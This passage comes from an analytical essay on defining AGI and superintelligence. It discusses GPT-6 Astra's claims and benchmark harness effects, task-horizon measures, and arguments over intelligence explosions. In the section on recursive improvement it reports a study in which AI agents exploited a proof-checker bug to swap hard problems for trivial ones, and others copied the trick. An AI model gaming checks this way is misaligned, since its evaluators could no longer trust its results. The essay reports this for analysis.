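These definitions would matter less if AI improved evenly. A machine that improved at the same rate in every subject would pass the median adult at everything, then the typical professional, then the best specialist, and people would disagree only about which of these points counts as AGI. When capability is jagged, progress doesn't follow this order. A system might overtake the best programmers in 2026 and the typical lawyer in 2028, but be unable to learn a new job over several months until 2035. AGI would then arrive in 2026 by a definition based on programming, perhaps in 2028 by one based on most professional work, and no earlier than 2035 by Voss's "any cognitive task".

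Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, expected AGI to be uneven in this way. StationLM's *OpenAI President Greg Brockman*, a set of notes on a podcast from spring 2026, quotes him as saying that AGI was coming within a couple of years but was "still going to be jagged". He expected AI's minimum level of performance to rise enough that it could do almost any intellectual task that people do on a computer. For Brockman, then, a system could have serious weaknesses and still be AGI, as long as its worst computer work was good enough. In September he told Fortune (2026) that he had imagined AGI as one big moment, but that it had come in bits and pieces.

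### GPT-6 Astra and the claims of September 2026

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. The model can operate a computer by itself to fill in forms, update records, build websites and test software. At the press briefing, Brockman said of AGI, "For me personally, I do think we're there," according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Astra as Brockman Says the ‘AGI Era’ Has Arrived*. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that he left users to decide whether Astra met the definition. OpenAI did not formally claim AGI in its launch materials.

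Three days later Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chip maker Nvidia, wrote on X without qualification, "AGI has arrived." TNW's *Jensen Huang says AGI has arrived, and 400,000 more GPUs are coming* (2026) notes that OpenAI had trained Astra on Nvidia's chips and that Nvidia had put $30 billion into OpenAI in February. These ties give Huang a motive to make the claim, but they don't show that it is false.

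AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out that neither man specified a definition, a test or a standard of evidence. Brockman came closer before the launch, in Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*. He called AGI "this blurry thing" and said that somewhere among the previous model, Astra and the next one, "we're going to cross most people's AGI threshold". This claim is about people's definitions, so a survey could check it, and it could be true even if no definition is the correct one.

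Huang had announced AGI before. In March the podcaster Lex Fridman defined AGI as AI that could start a technology company and build it up to a value of $1 billion, and asked him when that would be possible. "I think it's now. I think we've achieved AGI," Huang replied, according to Fortune (2026). He added that the company would not have to keep its value, so a briefly popular app might qualify. If AGI already existed in March, it could not have arrived with Astra in September unless Huang had changed his definition.

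Whether Astra qualifies as AGI depends on the definition. It does by Agüera y Arcas's standard, but so did the language models of 2023.

The public evidence falls short of the charter's standard. Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve* collects the most relevant results, all reported by OpenAI. Astra completed 72.6 per cent of the tasks in OSWorld 2.0, a test of operating a computer, and took about 40 minutes per task. Its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, completed 65.7 per cent and took 75 minutes per task. On a set of realistic office tasks Astra scored 59.3 per cent. Its score on AutomationBench, a test of automating office processes that involve several steps, was 41.4 per cent.

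These figures show that Astra can do a good deal of work unaided, but not that it outperforms people, because they are success rates with no human scores for comparison. An office worker might score 30 per cent on AutomationBench, or 95 per cent. There is also evidence of jaggedness in the economic results. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that the testing firm Artificial Analysis found Astra improved on long pieces of knowledge work but got worse on banking support and on a benchmark that weights tasks by economic value.

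Voss's "any task" definition is harder to meet, because a single failure is enough to rule a system out. Toby Walsh, chief scientist of the University of New South Wales AI Institute, confidently predicted to Information Age that people would find trivial things that an eight-year-old can do and Astra cannot. His prediction seems likely to be right.

The consultancy Forrester counts Astra as AGI. In August 2025 it had published criteria that called for a system to learn, collaborate and build its own tools, with a low first stage called "competent". In *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent*, Forrester judges that Astra has barely reached that stage. Forrester did at least write its definition in advance, but a "competent" system only has to be effective within a specific domain and under close supervision, which many people would call the opposite of general.

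Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and a frequent critic of AI companies, replied that Huang had given "no evidence and no definitions". Marcus pointed to a list of ten tasks he had drawn up with Miles Brundage. They proposed that a system able to do at least eight would be strong evidence of generality. Forrester objects that several of the tasks are closer to superintelligence than to AGI, and accuses critics of moving the goalposts. The objection to the tasks is reasonable if a person of ordinary ability could not do them, but Marcus and Brundage had published their list before Astra existed.

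Transformative AI means AI whose effects rival those of the Industrial Revolution. A model released to a limited set of customers in September cannot have had such effects by the end of that month, and no benchmark measures whether it is powerful enough to have them eventually.

The AGI Society, a research association connected with the annual AGI conference, compared Astra with a long list of tests that researchers have proposed over the decades, and found that none was generally accepted. For some tests, including Turing's imitation game, the evidence came from earlier GPT models rather than from Astra. The most spectacular result of that week, a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, an open question about the mathematics of fluids, also came from a different model. By OpenAI's account, a more capable internal model produced the proof, and Astra only helped to formalise and check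 it. If that is right, nobody has yet shown that a single system can both prove theorems and do everyday tasks such as booking tennis courts.

### Two scores for one model

The best evidence that Astra learns as people do comes from ARC-AGI-3, ARC Prize's set of small puzzle games. Players receive no instructions and must work out by experiment what the controls do, what the goal is and how to reach it. They score higher for using fewer moves. ARC Prize tested about 500 members of the public and set the standard for each level at the median number of moves among those who completed it.

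Astra scored 62.7 per cent in one set-up and 99.9 per cent in another. The difference comes from the *harness*, the software that connects a model to a test and determines what the model can remember. ARC Prize's standard harness is the same for every company's models, and carries forward only the notes a model writes. The "provider adapter" uses features that OpenAI built for its own models. It keeps the model's private reasoning from one move to the next, and summarises the history of the game when that history gets too long.

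OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (July 2026) explains why this matters. It reports that ARC Prize's harness discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning after every move. The model could see its past moves, with brief notes, but not the plan behind them, so it had to work out the game anew each time. Once the record passed 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest part. When OpenAI's researchers kept the reasoning and summarised the history instead of cutting it off, the model's score on the public games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent.

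Astra's results fit this explanation. Developers can set how much reasoning the model does before each move. With the standard harness, its score rose from 17.5 per cent at low effort to 62.7 per cent at maximum. With the adapter, it scored between 96.7 and 99.9 per cent at every setting, including the one with no extra reasoning. A player who remembers how a game works needs little thought to choose the next move. The adapter runs were also cheaper, with the best score costing about $19,000, compared with $26,000 for the best standard score.

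The 62.7 per cent score is the right one for comparing companies, because ARC Prize tested rival models with the same standard harness. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8 per cent there, so Astra made a large improvement even by this lower score. The adapter score seems fairer for comparing Astra with people, since human testers could also remember their reasoning between moves. But ARC Prize believes that a future AGI should be able to solve the games under the standard conditions, where it must decide for itself what to write down.

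How good Astra's score looks also depends on which people it is compared with. ARC Prize says that humans can solve 100 per cent of the environments, which makes 62.7 per cent look poor. But OpenAI estimated from the game logs that the *average* tester scored 48 per cent on the public games. The comparison is rough, because OpenAI has an interest in a low human figure and Astra's official scores come from a different, unpublished set of games. Still, Astra may have beaten the average tester even with the standard harness.

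By Chollet's definition, Astra passes one test of efficient learning, because with the adapter it needed fewer moves than the human baseline on 96 per cent of the levels. ARC Prize called this a major milestone but said it was not claiming AGI, because the games have fixed rules and clear goals, which the real world often lacks. Its co-founder Mike Knoop wrote that "we lack evidence to call this AGI yet". Moves in a game are also only one kind of experience. If the training data count too, Astra learns far less efficiently than any child. Joscha Bach, another early AGI researcher, told Musser that a truly intelligent system would not need to devour the entire internet first.

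Another reason not to treat 99.9 per cent as the arrival of AGI is that a harness can greatly improve an older model's results. TNW reports that Claude Opus 5, an older model from a rival company, went from 30.2 per cent to clearing every level with a harness built by Nvidia. Anyone who calls Astra AGI because of its score with the adapter would have to consider calling Claude Opus 5 AGI too, or else credit the harness rather than the model.

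### Is AGI a useful milestone?

Some critics would abandon the threshold rather than redefine it. In *AGI is not a milestone* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor argued that no level of capability will bring sudden economic effects, because firms and institutions take years to adapt to a new technology. If so, an announcement that AGI has arrived would not require any particular immediate action from companies or governments. Borhane Blili-Hamelin and colleagues also argued in 2025 against making AGI the guiding goal of AI research. They held that the term creates an illusion of agreement and hides choices about whose needs the technology should serve. They wanted researchers to pursue more specific goals.

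The dispute over Astra supports both complaints. Brockman, Huang, Forrester and Marcus argued about whether AGI had arrived without agreeing on a test for it. Even OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had called AGI "a very poorly defined term" a few days before the launch, according to Hindustan Times' *GPT-6 Astra*. Fletcher and Khan add that companies define AGI to suit their products and business models. They also say that when a contract depends on AGI, as OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft once did, the parties have reasons to delay the announcement or make it vague.

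The best reply is that a vague threshold can still be useful, so vagueness alone is not a reason to drop the term. Old age is real even though it starts at no exact birthday, and governments that need a pension age choose one. In the same way, a lawmaker or forecaster can pick a version of AGI, state the four choices that define it, and test for it.

The argument about slow adoption is also incomplete, because it covers only effects that depend on firms reorganising themselves, such as job losses. OpenAI says that Astra is its first model to cross the "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity, meaning it can find unknown flaws in well-defended systems and build working attacks on them largely by itself. A criminal with access to such a model could use it before firms had reorganised.

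This reply defends the idea of a capability threshold better than it defends AGI as one. The cybersecurity threshold matters whether or not Astra can pass an eight-year-old's test, and OpenAI acted on it by restricting the most dangerous abilities to a small group of vetted users. AISafety.info lists other thresholds that an AI could reach without being AGI. *Seed AI* can program AI well enough to start a process of self-improvement, and *uncontrollable AI* can defeat any attempt to correct or restrict it. A threshold for a particular danger is more useful than AGI for decisions about that danger. AGI remains a convenient name for a broad range of capability, and Goertzel, who did as much as anyone to spread the term, calls the human level "an arbitrary point".

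### Grading by the length of tasks

Richard Ngo's *t-AGI* scheme avoids the argument over a single threshold by rating systems on a scale of time. Ngo defines a system as a t-AGI if it beats most human experts on most cognitive tasks when the experts have time *t* for each, so a system might be a "1-second AGI" or a "1-month AGI". This definition specifies which tasks and people to use for comparison, and expresses the vague term "human-level" as a time limit that can be raised.

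Grading by task length is sensible because long tasks are harder in several ways. A person who spends a month on a project has to keep a goal in mind, notice mistakes, learn what the project requires and remember it. In Forrester's assessment, Astra lost what it had taught itself during the puzzle games when the run ended, and it does not adapt to a colleague's preferences over months. A system with that weakness might be an excellent 1-hour AGI but fall far short of being a 1-year AGI.

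METR's task horizon turns a similar idea into a measurement. Its researchers time skilled people on a collection of tasks, give the same tasks to an AI system and fit a curve to show how the system's success rate falls as tasks get longer. They then read off the length at which the curve passes 50 per cent, or 80 per cent for a stricter standard. A simple curve of this kind is

*p*(*t*) = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)<sup>*b*</sup>)

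where *p* is the chance of success, *t* is the time a skilled person needs, *h* is the horizon at 50 per cent, and *b* determines how steeply success falls.

If a system has a four-hour horizon at 50 per cent and *b* is 1, the equation gives *t*/*h* = 1/4 at 80 per cent, so the horizon is one hour. At 99 per cent it gives *t*/*h* = 1/99, or less than two and a half minutes. The four-hour horizon may be the relevant one for a research team that can discard failed attempts, but a hospital that wants the system to handle prescriptions unsupervised should use the 99 per cent horizon or an even shorter one. Two people with the same data can therefore differ by a factor of about a hundred in how capable they judge the system to be, only because one of them needs it to be right more often.

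However, a four-hour task horizon does not make a system a "4-hour AGI". Ngo's scheme covers most cognitive tasks, whereas METR has drawn its tasks mainly from software work, where a program can often check the answer. Because AI capability is uneven across tasks, it is risky to assume the result holds for law or teaching. Real jobs also involve unclear goals and conflicting instructions. Fletcher and Khan think these conditions best reveal human intelligence and that benchmarks mostly leave them out.

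The method also has an upper limit. If a system succeeds at nearly every task in the collection, the curve never falls to 50 per cent within the range of the tasks, so researchers have to extrapolate the horizon. They can add longer tasks, but they have to pay skilled people to spend days or weeks on each one to find out how long it takes, and measuring more capable systems requires more of this labour.

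## Superintelligence and its relation to human-level AI

A definition of superintelligence must specify how far a system has to exceed human ability, and whether to compare it with one person or with many. For example, a system might be better at physics than any individual physicist and still achieve less than a large physics laboratory. Some researchers doubt that the distinction between human-level AI and superintelligence matters much, because they expect AI to go from one to the other within months. If they are right, most debates about human-level AI are in effect about superintelligence.

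### Definitions since 1965

Good compared his "ultraintelligent machine" with the cleverest individual, so it did not have to beat a team.

In *The Singularity* (2010), the philosopher David Chalmers distinguished three levels of machine intelligence. "AI" is at least as intelligent as an average person, and "AI+" is more intelligent than the most intelligent person. "AI++" is at least as far beyond the most intelligent person as that person is beyond a mouse, a comparison that suggests the size of the gap but doesn't provide a way to measure it.

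Bostrom's *Superintelligence* counts any intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually all domains of interest. He described three forms:

- *Speed superintelligence* can do everything a human mind can do, but much faster.
- *Collective superintelligence* consists of many smaller intellects that together far outperform any existing group or system across many general fields.
- *Quality superintelligence* is at least as fast as a human mind and vastly cleverer.

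Any idea a speed superintelligence had would be one that a person could also have had, given enough time. *Can Intelligence Explode?* (2012) likewise distinguishes a "speed explosion" from an "intelligence explosion".

Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) use a more demanding definition of superintelligence (ASI) in *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report. They use "AGI" for a system that roughly matches the median person on most cognitive tasks, whereas an ASI must outperform large, well-coordinated groups of experts on virtually all tasks. As a guide, they imagine tens of thousands of experts working on a single problem for ten years with 2010 technology. An ASI should reliably do better, and perhaps finish ten times sooner.

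Genewein and colleagues limit the experts to 2010 technology because experts who could use any technology might build a superintelligence first and let it solve the problem, so no system could ever beat them. They also considered defining ASI as AI whose results no longer improve when people help it. They rejected this definition partly because it wrongly suggests that people would be obsolete, when someone would still have to decide which results were worth having.

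Keep the Future Human's *What are AGI and superintelligence?* also compares superintelligence with collective human expertise, but it reserves "full" AGI for systems that match or exceed top experts at roughly all intellectual tasks. A system that only matched top experts would be full AGI by this definition, but Genewein and colleagues would place it between AGI and ASI. Two forecasters who expect the same systems on the same dates could therefore disagree about the time between AGI and superintelligence, because one measures it from when AI matches the median person and the other from when it matches top experts.

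### The Legg–Hutter measure and AIXI

Genewein and colleagues support the idea that intelligence continues well past the human level with a measure that two of them, Legg and Hutter, published in 2007. The measure is a weighted sum of the rewards, each at most 1, that an agent can expect in all computable environments. Each extra bit in the shortest program for an environment halves that environment's weight.

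An environment that needs a 10-bit program has a weight of about one in a thousand, and one that needs a 20-bit program about one in a million. Improving an agent's reward by 0.001 in the 10-bit environment therefore raises its score about as much as taking it from complete failure to the maximum reward in the 20-bit one. A realistic simulation of running a hospital would need a very long program, so that task has almost no weight in the measure by itself.

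The agent with the highest possible score is called AIXI. It starts with every computable hypothesis about its environment and gives simpler hypotheses more weight. As observations come in, it updates those weights by the rules of probability and chooses the actions with the highest expected long-run reward.

The scale has a top because no machine can beat AIXI's average score over all computable environments, but this does not establish how close a real machine can get. No computer can run AIXI, because its calculations would never finish. Programs can approximate it, but the brute-force versions need rapidly growing amounts of computing power for each equal step in intelligence. A specialised program may beat AIXI on a particular set of tests, since AIXI is only the best on average.

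That average may be the wrong one for our purposes, because it covers all computable worlds and we live in only one. Two agents with the same score can also be good at different things, so a high score alone would not show that a system outperforms experts at virtually everything. Genewein and colleagues use the measure, without applying it literally, to argue that nothing in the theory makes human intelligence a limit.

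### From human level to superintelligence

The argument that human-level AI would soon become superintelligence runs roughly as follows:

1. Human-level AI is software, so its owners can copy it along with everything it has learned.
2. With enough computing power, the copies can think much faster than people.
3. The copies can share what they learn, so one copy's experience can improve all of them.
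4. The supply of computing power, and the efficiency of the programs that use it, will keep growing quickly.
5. The copies can do AI research, which will make later systems cheaper or more capable.
6. Enough fast, well-coordinated and improving copies will outperform any human organisation.
7. Therefore superintelligence will follow soon after human-level AI.

The claims about copying and sharing are the safest because they describe things that people already do with software. A hospital that wants another surgeon has to wait years for someone to train, but a company can start another copy of a program in minutes. The argument also doesn't need all of its claims to be true. If computing power keeps growing and large groups of copies work well together, no single copy has to become cleverer than a person. A few much cleverer systems might also be enough if AI research goes very well.

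Genewein and colleagues describe four pathways from AGI to ASI, which could operate at the same time:

- *Scaling*, in which developers train larger models with more data and computing power. They may run out of good human-written text this decade, although simulations and AI-generated data might replace it.
- *New algorithms* that extend or replace today's large neural networks. Nobody can forecast a breakthrough of this kind, or what it would cost to use.
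- *Groups of agents*, such as automated companies. An AI chief executive could talk to every employee directly, so the company would need fewer layers of management. But human groups also gain from having members with different skills, and it is unclear how much identical copies would gain.
- *Recursive improvement*, in which AI systems produce better designs, better training data or a better division of labour, and the improved systems then do the same.

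Recursive improvement requires a reliable way to tell whether a new system is better, and agents can exploit mistakes in the scoring. Genewein and colleagues cite a 2026 case study by Paglieri and colleagues, who had a group of agents prove mathematical conjectures at a simulated conference. One agent found that a bug in the automatic proof checker let it replace a hard problem with a trivial one, and others soon copied the trick. Some agents objected and tried to alert the organisers. A developer who had used the scores to select the best mathematicians would have selected for cheating. People can catch some cheating by checking the work, but that becomes harder as the work goes beyond what they understand.

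Another possible obstacle is that today's models learn mostly from concepts people have already formed. Genewein and colleagues think it highly improbable that a modern model trained only on science from before Newton would develop general relativity. If AI systems have to discover new concepts through physical experiments, they can progress only as fast as the experiments allow. This might keep individual systems near the human level, though large groups of them could still exceed it. Governments might also deliberately slow AI development, especially after a serious accident, unless they are more afraid of falling behind their rivals.

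### The arithmetic of effective compute

*Effective compute* combines the amount of computing hardware with the efficiency of the programs that run on it. Genewein and colleagues multiply three annual growth factors from the past decade: 1.5 for computing power per dollar, 2.5 for spending on hardware and 3 for the efficiency of algorithms. The product is 11.25, which they round down to 10. Three years at that rate would multiply effective compute by 1,000, and ten years by 10 billion. A company that can run one copy of a system today could then run more copies than there are people on Earth.

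Small changes in the factors compound into large differences over ten years. Some estimates have algorithms improving sixfold a year instead of threefold, which would double the annual growth factor and make the ten-year total about 1,000 times larger. The growth in spending looks the hardest to sustain. If spending grew 2.5-fold a year, it would rise about 9,500-fold in a decade, from $100 billion a year to nearly a quadrillion dollars, which is several times the output of the world economy.

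The argument that AI will become cheap does not depend on that growth. Genewein and colleagues calculate that better hardware and algorithms alone would cut the cost of running a fixed AI task by a factor of at least 4 each year. At that minimum rate, a job that costs $1 billion today would cost about $250,000 in six years and just under $1,000 in ten. They call the resulting mass production of mental work *cognitive industrialisation*. It could happen even if the best systems stopped becoming more capable.

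These rates also roughly indicate how long it would take to go from the first human-level system to a very large group of them. Suppose the system's owner can at first afford to run only one copy. If effective compute grows tenfold each year, the owner could run a million copies after six years. If instead costs fall by a factor of four each year and the budget stays the same, it would take ten years. An owner who can afford 1,000 copies at the start would need three years at the first rate or five at the second.

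So if the first human-level system takes a lot of compute to run, growth in compute produces a gap of years. For the gap to be months, the system would have to need so little compute that developers could run huge numbers of copies from the start, or AI research would have to speed up dramatically. The gap could also be longer than these figures, because developers may use the extra compute for larger models or research instead of more copies.

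### Thorstad's objections

In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, Thorstad (2024) accepts for the sake of argument that AI may approach human intelligence. He disputes the singularity hypothesis, which holds that self-improving AI would then quickly become orders of magnitude more intelligent than the average person. He considers this an extraordinary claim that needs extraordinary evidence, and argues that neither Chalmers nor Bostrom provides it.

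Chalmers relied on a "proportionality thesis", that an increase in intelligence always brings at least a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. His evidence was that Turing, whose design ability was only somewhat greater than an average person's, helped to create the computer, while the average person created nothing comparable. Thorstad replies that this is a single observation from the earliest days of computing, when the easy discoveries were still available, so it cannot show that the returns will stay as high through many rounds of self-improvement. He adds that some of Turing's contemporaries were probably more intelligent than him but much worse at designing computers.

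Bostrom's argument uses an equation:

rate of change of intelligence = optimisation power / recalcitrance

*Optimisation power* is the skilled effort that goes into improving a system, and *recalcitrance* is how much effort each further improvement takes. If the effort grows in proportion to the system's intelligence *I* and recalcitrance stays constant, intelligence grows exponentially. If recalcitrance is instead proportional to 1/*I*, the rate of growth is proportional to *I*<sup>2</sup>, and intelligence becomes infinite at a finite date. In Bostrom's example, intelligence grows a thousandfold in 17.9 months and becomes infinite by month 18.

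Bostrom supported the assumption of falling recalcitrance, meaning that improvements become easier, with Moore's law, the doubling of hardware capacity about every two years. He supposed that roughly constant effort had achieved this doubling. But according to a study by Bloom and colleagues that Thorstad cites, the research effort behind Moore's law rose eighteenfold between 1971 and 2014. This suggests that improvements were getting harder.

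Thorstad thinks that in nearly all research, good ideas eventually become harder to find. In the 1950s, a billion dollars of drug research, adjusted for inflation, led to more than 40 approved drugs in the United States. By the 2000s, the same amount led to fewer than one. Genewein and colleagues answer that AI could make researchers much easier to supply. At the rate of growth in effective compute they use, a company could have 18 times as many AI researchers in little more than a year. They admit that this helps only with the thinking, since the researchers would still have to run experiments.

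Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, explains how growth can explode even though ideas get harder to find. He starts from a standard economic model of research, in which *A* is the level of technology, *L* is the amount of research labour and δ is a constant:

d*A*/d*t* = δ*L*<sup>λ</sup>*A*<sup>1−β</sup>

The exponent λ measures how much extra researchers help. It is 1 if twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast, and lower if they duplicate each other's work. The higher β is, the faster ideas get harder to find. If AI does all the research and *A* stands for its efficiency, then *L* equals *A* multiplied by the amount of hardware. With a fixed amount of hardware, the rate of progress is then proportional to *A*<sup>1+λ−β</sup>.

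In this model, ideas get harder to find whenever β is above zero, but growth is faster than exponential whenever λ is greater than β. If λ is 0.6 and β is 0.4, the exponent is 1.2 and growth explodes. If β is 0.8 instead, the exponent is 0.8 and growth is slower than exponential. So Thorstad has to show that the difficulty of finding ideas rises quickly enough to outweigh the extra research labour, not just that it rises.

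Ord also gives sceptics a new argument. The model assumes that improvements feed back continuously, but in reality each round takes time, which he calls the *generation time*. If the first round took twelve months and every later round took half as long as the one before, infinitely many rounds would fit into two years, but developers would have only about 17 hours to design, train and test the tenth system. If each round has a minimum length, growth can still be faster than exponential, but it cannot become infinite at a finite date.

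If nine-tenths of a process becomes instantaneous and the rest stays the same, the whole process becomes only ten times faster. Thorstad uses this point to argue that a single bottleneck, such as building a chip factory, could hold up self-improvement. This is a strong objection to unlimited acceleration but a weaker one to a short gap between human-level AI and superintelligence. If AI made AI research ten times faster, researchers would do a decade's work in a year, even if the pace never increased again.

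Thorstad expects any method of improving AI to run into physical limits eventually. Transistors, for example, are already only about ten times the diameter of an atom. He also cites a 1960 model that fitted past population growth well but predicted an infinite population in 2026. Ord agrees that something will stop explosive growth before it becomes infinite, but points out that growth might first raise AI capabilities by many orders of magnitude. Neither argument shows how far AI could improve before reaching a limit.

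Thorstad cites a study of chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and oil exploration in which exponential increases in computing power brought only linear improvements in performance. He also notes that the number of transistors in the best circuits grew about 33-million-fold between 1972 and 2022, and doubts that computers became 33 million times more intelligent.

However, the chess result depends on the unit. Players' ratings use the Elo scale, on which every additional 400 points multiplies a player's expected odds by ten, so a linear rise in rating is an exponential rise in the odds of winning. This weakens Thorstad's evidence, but it also supports his complaint that his opponents have not said what they mean by intelligence, because "a thousand times more intelligent" has no clear meaning without a unit.

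*AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) summarises a related objection by Toby Walsh, that it is anthropocentric to expect self-improvement to take off at the human level. This seems right, but it is no reason to expect progress to stop at that level. Self-improvement depends on how good AI is at AI research, and AI could become very good at that before or after it matches people at everything else.

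On balance, Thorstad's objections make an unlimited intelligence explosion look unlikely, and they show that its defenders have not justified much confidence in it. The objections are weaker against the claim that superintelligence would follow human-level AI within several years, because that claim requires neither infinite growth nor a very intelligent individual system. Genewein and colleagues themselves call sustained explosive growth a strong assumption. With low confidence, they expect AI either to level off before AGI or to pass fairly smoothly from AGI to a weak form of ASI.

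### Two borderline cases

A company might run a million copies of a system with the abilities of a median office worker. No single copy is more than human-level, so the company has a superintelligence only if we judge the copies as a group. Good and Chalmers did not provide for judging them this way, but Bostrom's collective form of superintelligence and the DeepMind definition do.

The group of a million copies could easily do enough work. If we take the DeepMind benchmark to mean 30,000 experts working for ten years, that is 300,000 years of labour, which the group could match in less than four months. That might be enough for processing insurance claims or checking old records. But if no copy can follow a graduate physics textbook, adding more copies will not produce a new theory of gravity. At ordinary human speed, the group probably falls short of superintelligence, because it would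 not outperform experts at virtually all tasks.

Greater speed would make it harder to dismiss the case that many copies of a human-level system amount to superintelligence. If the copies ran a hundred times faster than people, each could do a century's worth of study in a year, and they could share what they learned. Some people of median ability become competent specialists after long training. Genewein and colleagues find it hard to deny that millions or billions of human-level systems, each running orders of magnitude faster than people, would amount to ASI. They also expect the first AGI to be superhuman at many tasks, which would make a group of its copies stronger than a group of median workers.

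A system that could prove theorems no mathematician can prove, but could not plan a holiday or write a good letter, would not be a superintelligence by any of these definitions, because they all require breadth. For the same reason, Genewein and colleagues exclude AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go, and AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins.

The mathematical system could still bring superintelligence closer without ever being human-level itself, if its proofs led to much more efficient ways of training AI. AI could therefore begin to improve itself before it reaches AGI.

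### What a superintelligence could not do

Genewein and colleagues warn that even ASI would be neither all-knowing nor all-powerful. No signal can travel faster than light, and no general method can solve some problems. A medical trial that has to follow patients for five years can't be shortened unless researchers can simulate the patients accurately enough to replace them. Building a power station takes time and materials however good the plans are.

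Such limits do little to help predict what ASI could do in practice. Playing provably perfect chess would require a search too large for any computer, but programs that use good approximations can already beat every human player. Likewise, nobody can work out from the laws of physics whether ASI could cure ageing or restore the climate. A claim that superintelligence could do something therefore needs an argument beyond the one that superintelligence will exist.

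### A gap of months or a gap of decades

Whether human-level AI can be discussed separately from superintelligence depends on how the time between their arrivals compares with the period a claim covers. Suppose an economist predicts what will happen to wages in the ten years after human-level AI arrives. If superintelligence follows in six months, it will exist for 95 per cent of that period, and a forecast that assumes machines stay at the human level will probably be useless. If it follows in thirty years, the economist can leave it out. Someone interested only in the first three months can leave it out even if the gap is six months.

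The economist also has to distinguish between the best AI that exists and the AI that most firms use. Superintelligence might be running in one laboratory while most firms are still learning to use human-level systems. Anyone predicting a cyberattack should consider the laboratory's system, while a prediction about accountancy jobs may depend more on the systems those firms use.

A short gap also means people have to prepare for superintelligence before human-level AI arrives, because there will be too little time afterwards. With a gap of decades, they could study human-level systems first and correct their mistakes. Thorstad adds that a long gap would give rivals more time to catch up with the leading project, and that safety methods developed today might be irrelevant to the AI that is eventually built. He also thinks later generations would know more and have more money to spend on the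 problem.

Nobody knows how long the gap between human-level AI and superintelligence will be, so someone making a long-range claim about human-level AI may need to state it separately for a long gap and a short one. A pension reform, for example, might work through twenty years of human-level AI but fail if superintelligence arrived in the second year. Its supporters could reasonably defend it by assuming a long gap, as long as they stated that assumption.

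## Arguing from present systems to future ones, and back

Suppose a chatbot fails a law exam and someone concludes that AI will never practise law. To get from one chatbot to all future systems, the speaker has to assume that whatever made this chatbot fail will also affect every later system. An assumption like this, which carries a conclusion from one capability level to another, is a *bridging premise*. People seldom state it, and it is often the weakest part of the argument. Etzioni's argument had a similar gap between when superintelligence will arrive and whether it will be dangerous.

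### From one success to general intelligence

Mitchell (2021), in *Why AI is Harder Than We Think*, collects announcements that a new machine is a "first step". Commentators said it of Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997. IBM said it of Watson, its question-answering system, and a headline called OpenAI's text generator GPT-3 a step towards general intelligence. For Deep Blue, the reasoning is:

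1. Deep Blue plays chess better than the world champion.
2. *Bridging premise:* skill at chess and general intelligence lie on one continuum, so a machine that improves at chess moves towards general intelligence.
3. Therefore Deep Blue is a step towards general intelligence.

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus called this the "first-step fallacy", a term he took from the logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel. His brother Stuart, an engineer, compared it to claiming that the first monkey to climb a tree was making progress towards landing on the moon. The monkey gets a few metres closer, but climbing trees cannot take it to the moon. Mitchell agrees with Dreyfus that the continuum leaves out common sense, the everyday knowledge of things and people that humans use without noticing.

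Deep Blue bears them out. It won by searching through huge numbers of chess positions, which was no help in holding a conversation. But what people said about GPT-3 has held up much better. OpenAI trained its successors in broadly the same way on a larger scale, and one of them, GPT-4.5, passed for human in Jones and Bergen's five-minute chats. To tell which approach would lead further, an observer needed to know how each machine worked and what else the same method could do, not just that both machines had done something impressive.

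A series of measurements is better evidence than a single success. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) put the task horizon at a 50 per cent success rate at about three and a half minutes for GPT-4, released in March 2023, and 214 minutes for GPT-5, released in August 2025. That is roughly six doublings in 29 months, and METR's later correction, which lowered recent values by up to a fifth, barely changes that rate. A trend like this implies a value for the next model, so later measurements can show it to be wrong. A single success makes no such prediction, and it may be famous only because nobody publicises the failures.

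Even so, arguing from a trend also requires a bridging premise, that the trend will continue. In *If and Then*, Nordmann (2007) quotes the draft minutes of a workshop on devices that let paralysed people spell out words by concentrating. The speed had risen from 2 bits a minute in 2002 to 40 bits, or five letters, a minute about four years later. "Assuming a similar rate of progress", the devices might match natural speech by 2020, according to the minutes.

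The phrase "similar rate" can mean very different things. At 150 words a minute, speech comes to about 7,200 bits a minute if each letter or space counts as 8 bits. The speed would reach that level in about seven years if it kept multiplying by 20 every four years, but would take about 750 years if it kept rising by 38 bits a minute every four years. Two measurements are not enough to distinguish between these possibilities. METR has measured many models, which makes the shape of its curve much easier to judge, but not how long the trend will continue.

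The trend must also track the ability being forecast. Nordmann doubted that picking letters by concentration was a step towards transmitting thoughts at all. Mitchell makes a similar complaint about AI tests named after broad human skills. Headlines announced that computers were getting better than humans at reading after machines outscored people on a "reading comprehension" test, but some of those machines had learned statistical shortcuts that would not help them with other texts. For the same reason, METR's trend is good evidence that next year's models will handle longer programming tasks, but much weaker evidence about when AI could run a hospital.

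### From one failure to all machines

According to his opponents, Dreyfus was less careful when he argued in the other direction. In *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus*, Papert (1968) mocks him for arguing that nobody could reasonably expect a computer-controlled arm to be quick enough for ping-pong. Papert was an AI researcher and his summary is hostile, so Dreyfus may have put the point more cautiously. In 2024 Google DeepMind reported that its table-tennis robot had won 13 of 29 matches against people.

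Turing had already replied to arguments like this in 1950, under the heading "Arguments from Various Disabilities". He imagined a critic who grants that machines can do many things but insists that nobody will ever make one that can do X. His examples of X included being kind, having a sense of humour, learning from experience and enjoying strawberries and cream. Critics rarely gave any reasons, he wrote, but he thought they were reasoning roughly like this:

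1. None of the thousands of machines I have seen can do X.
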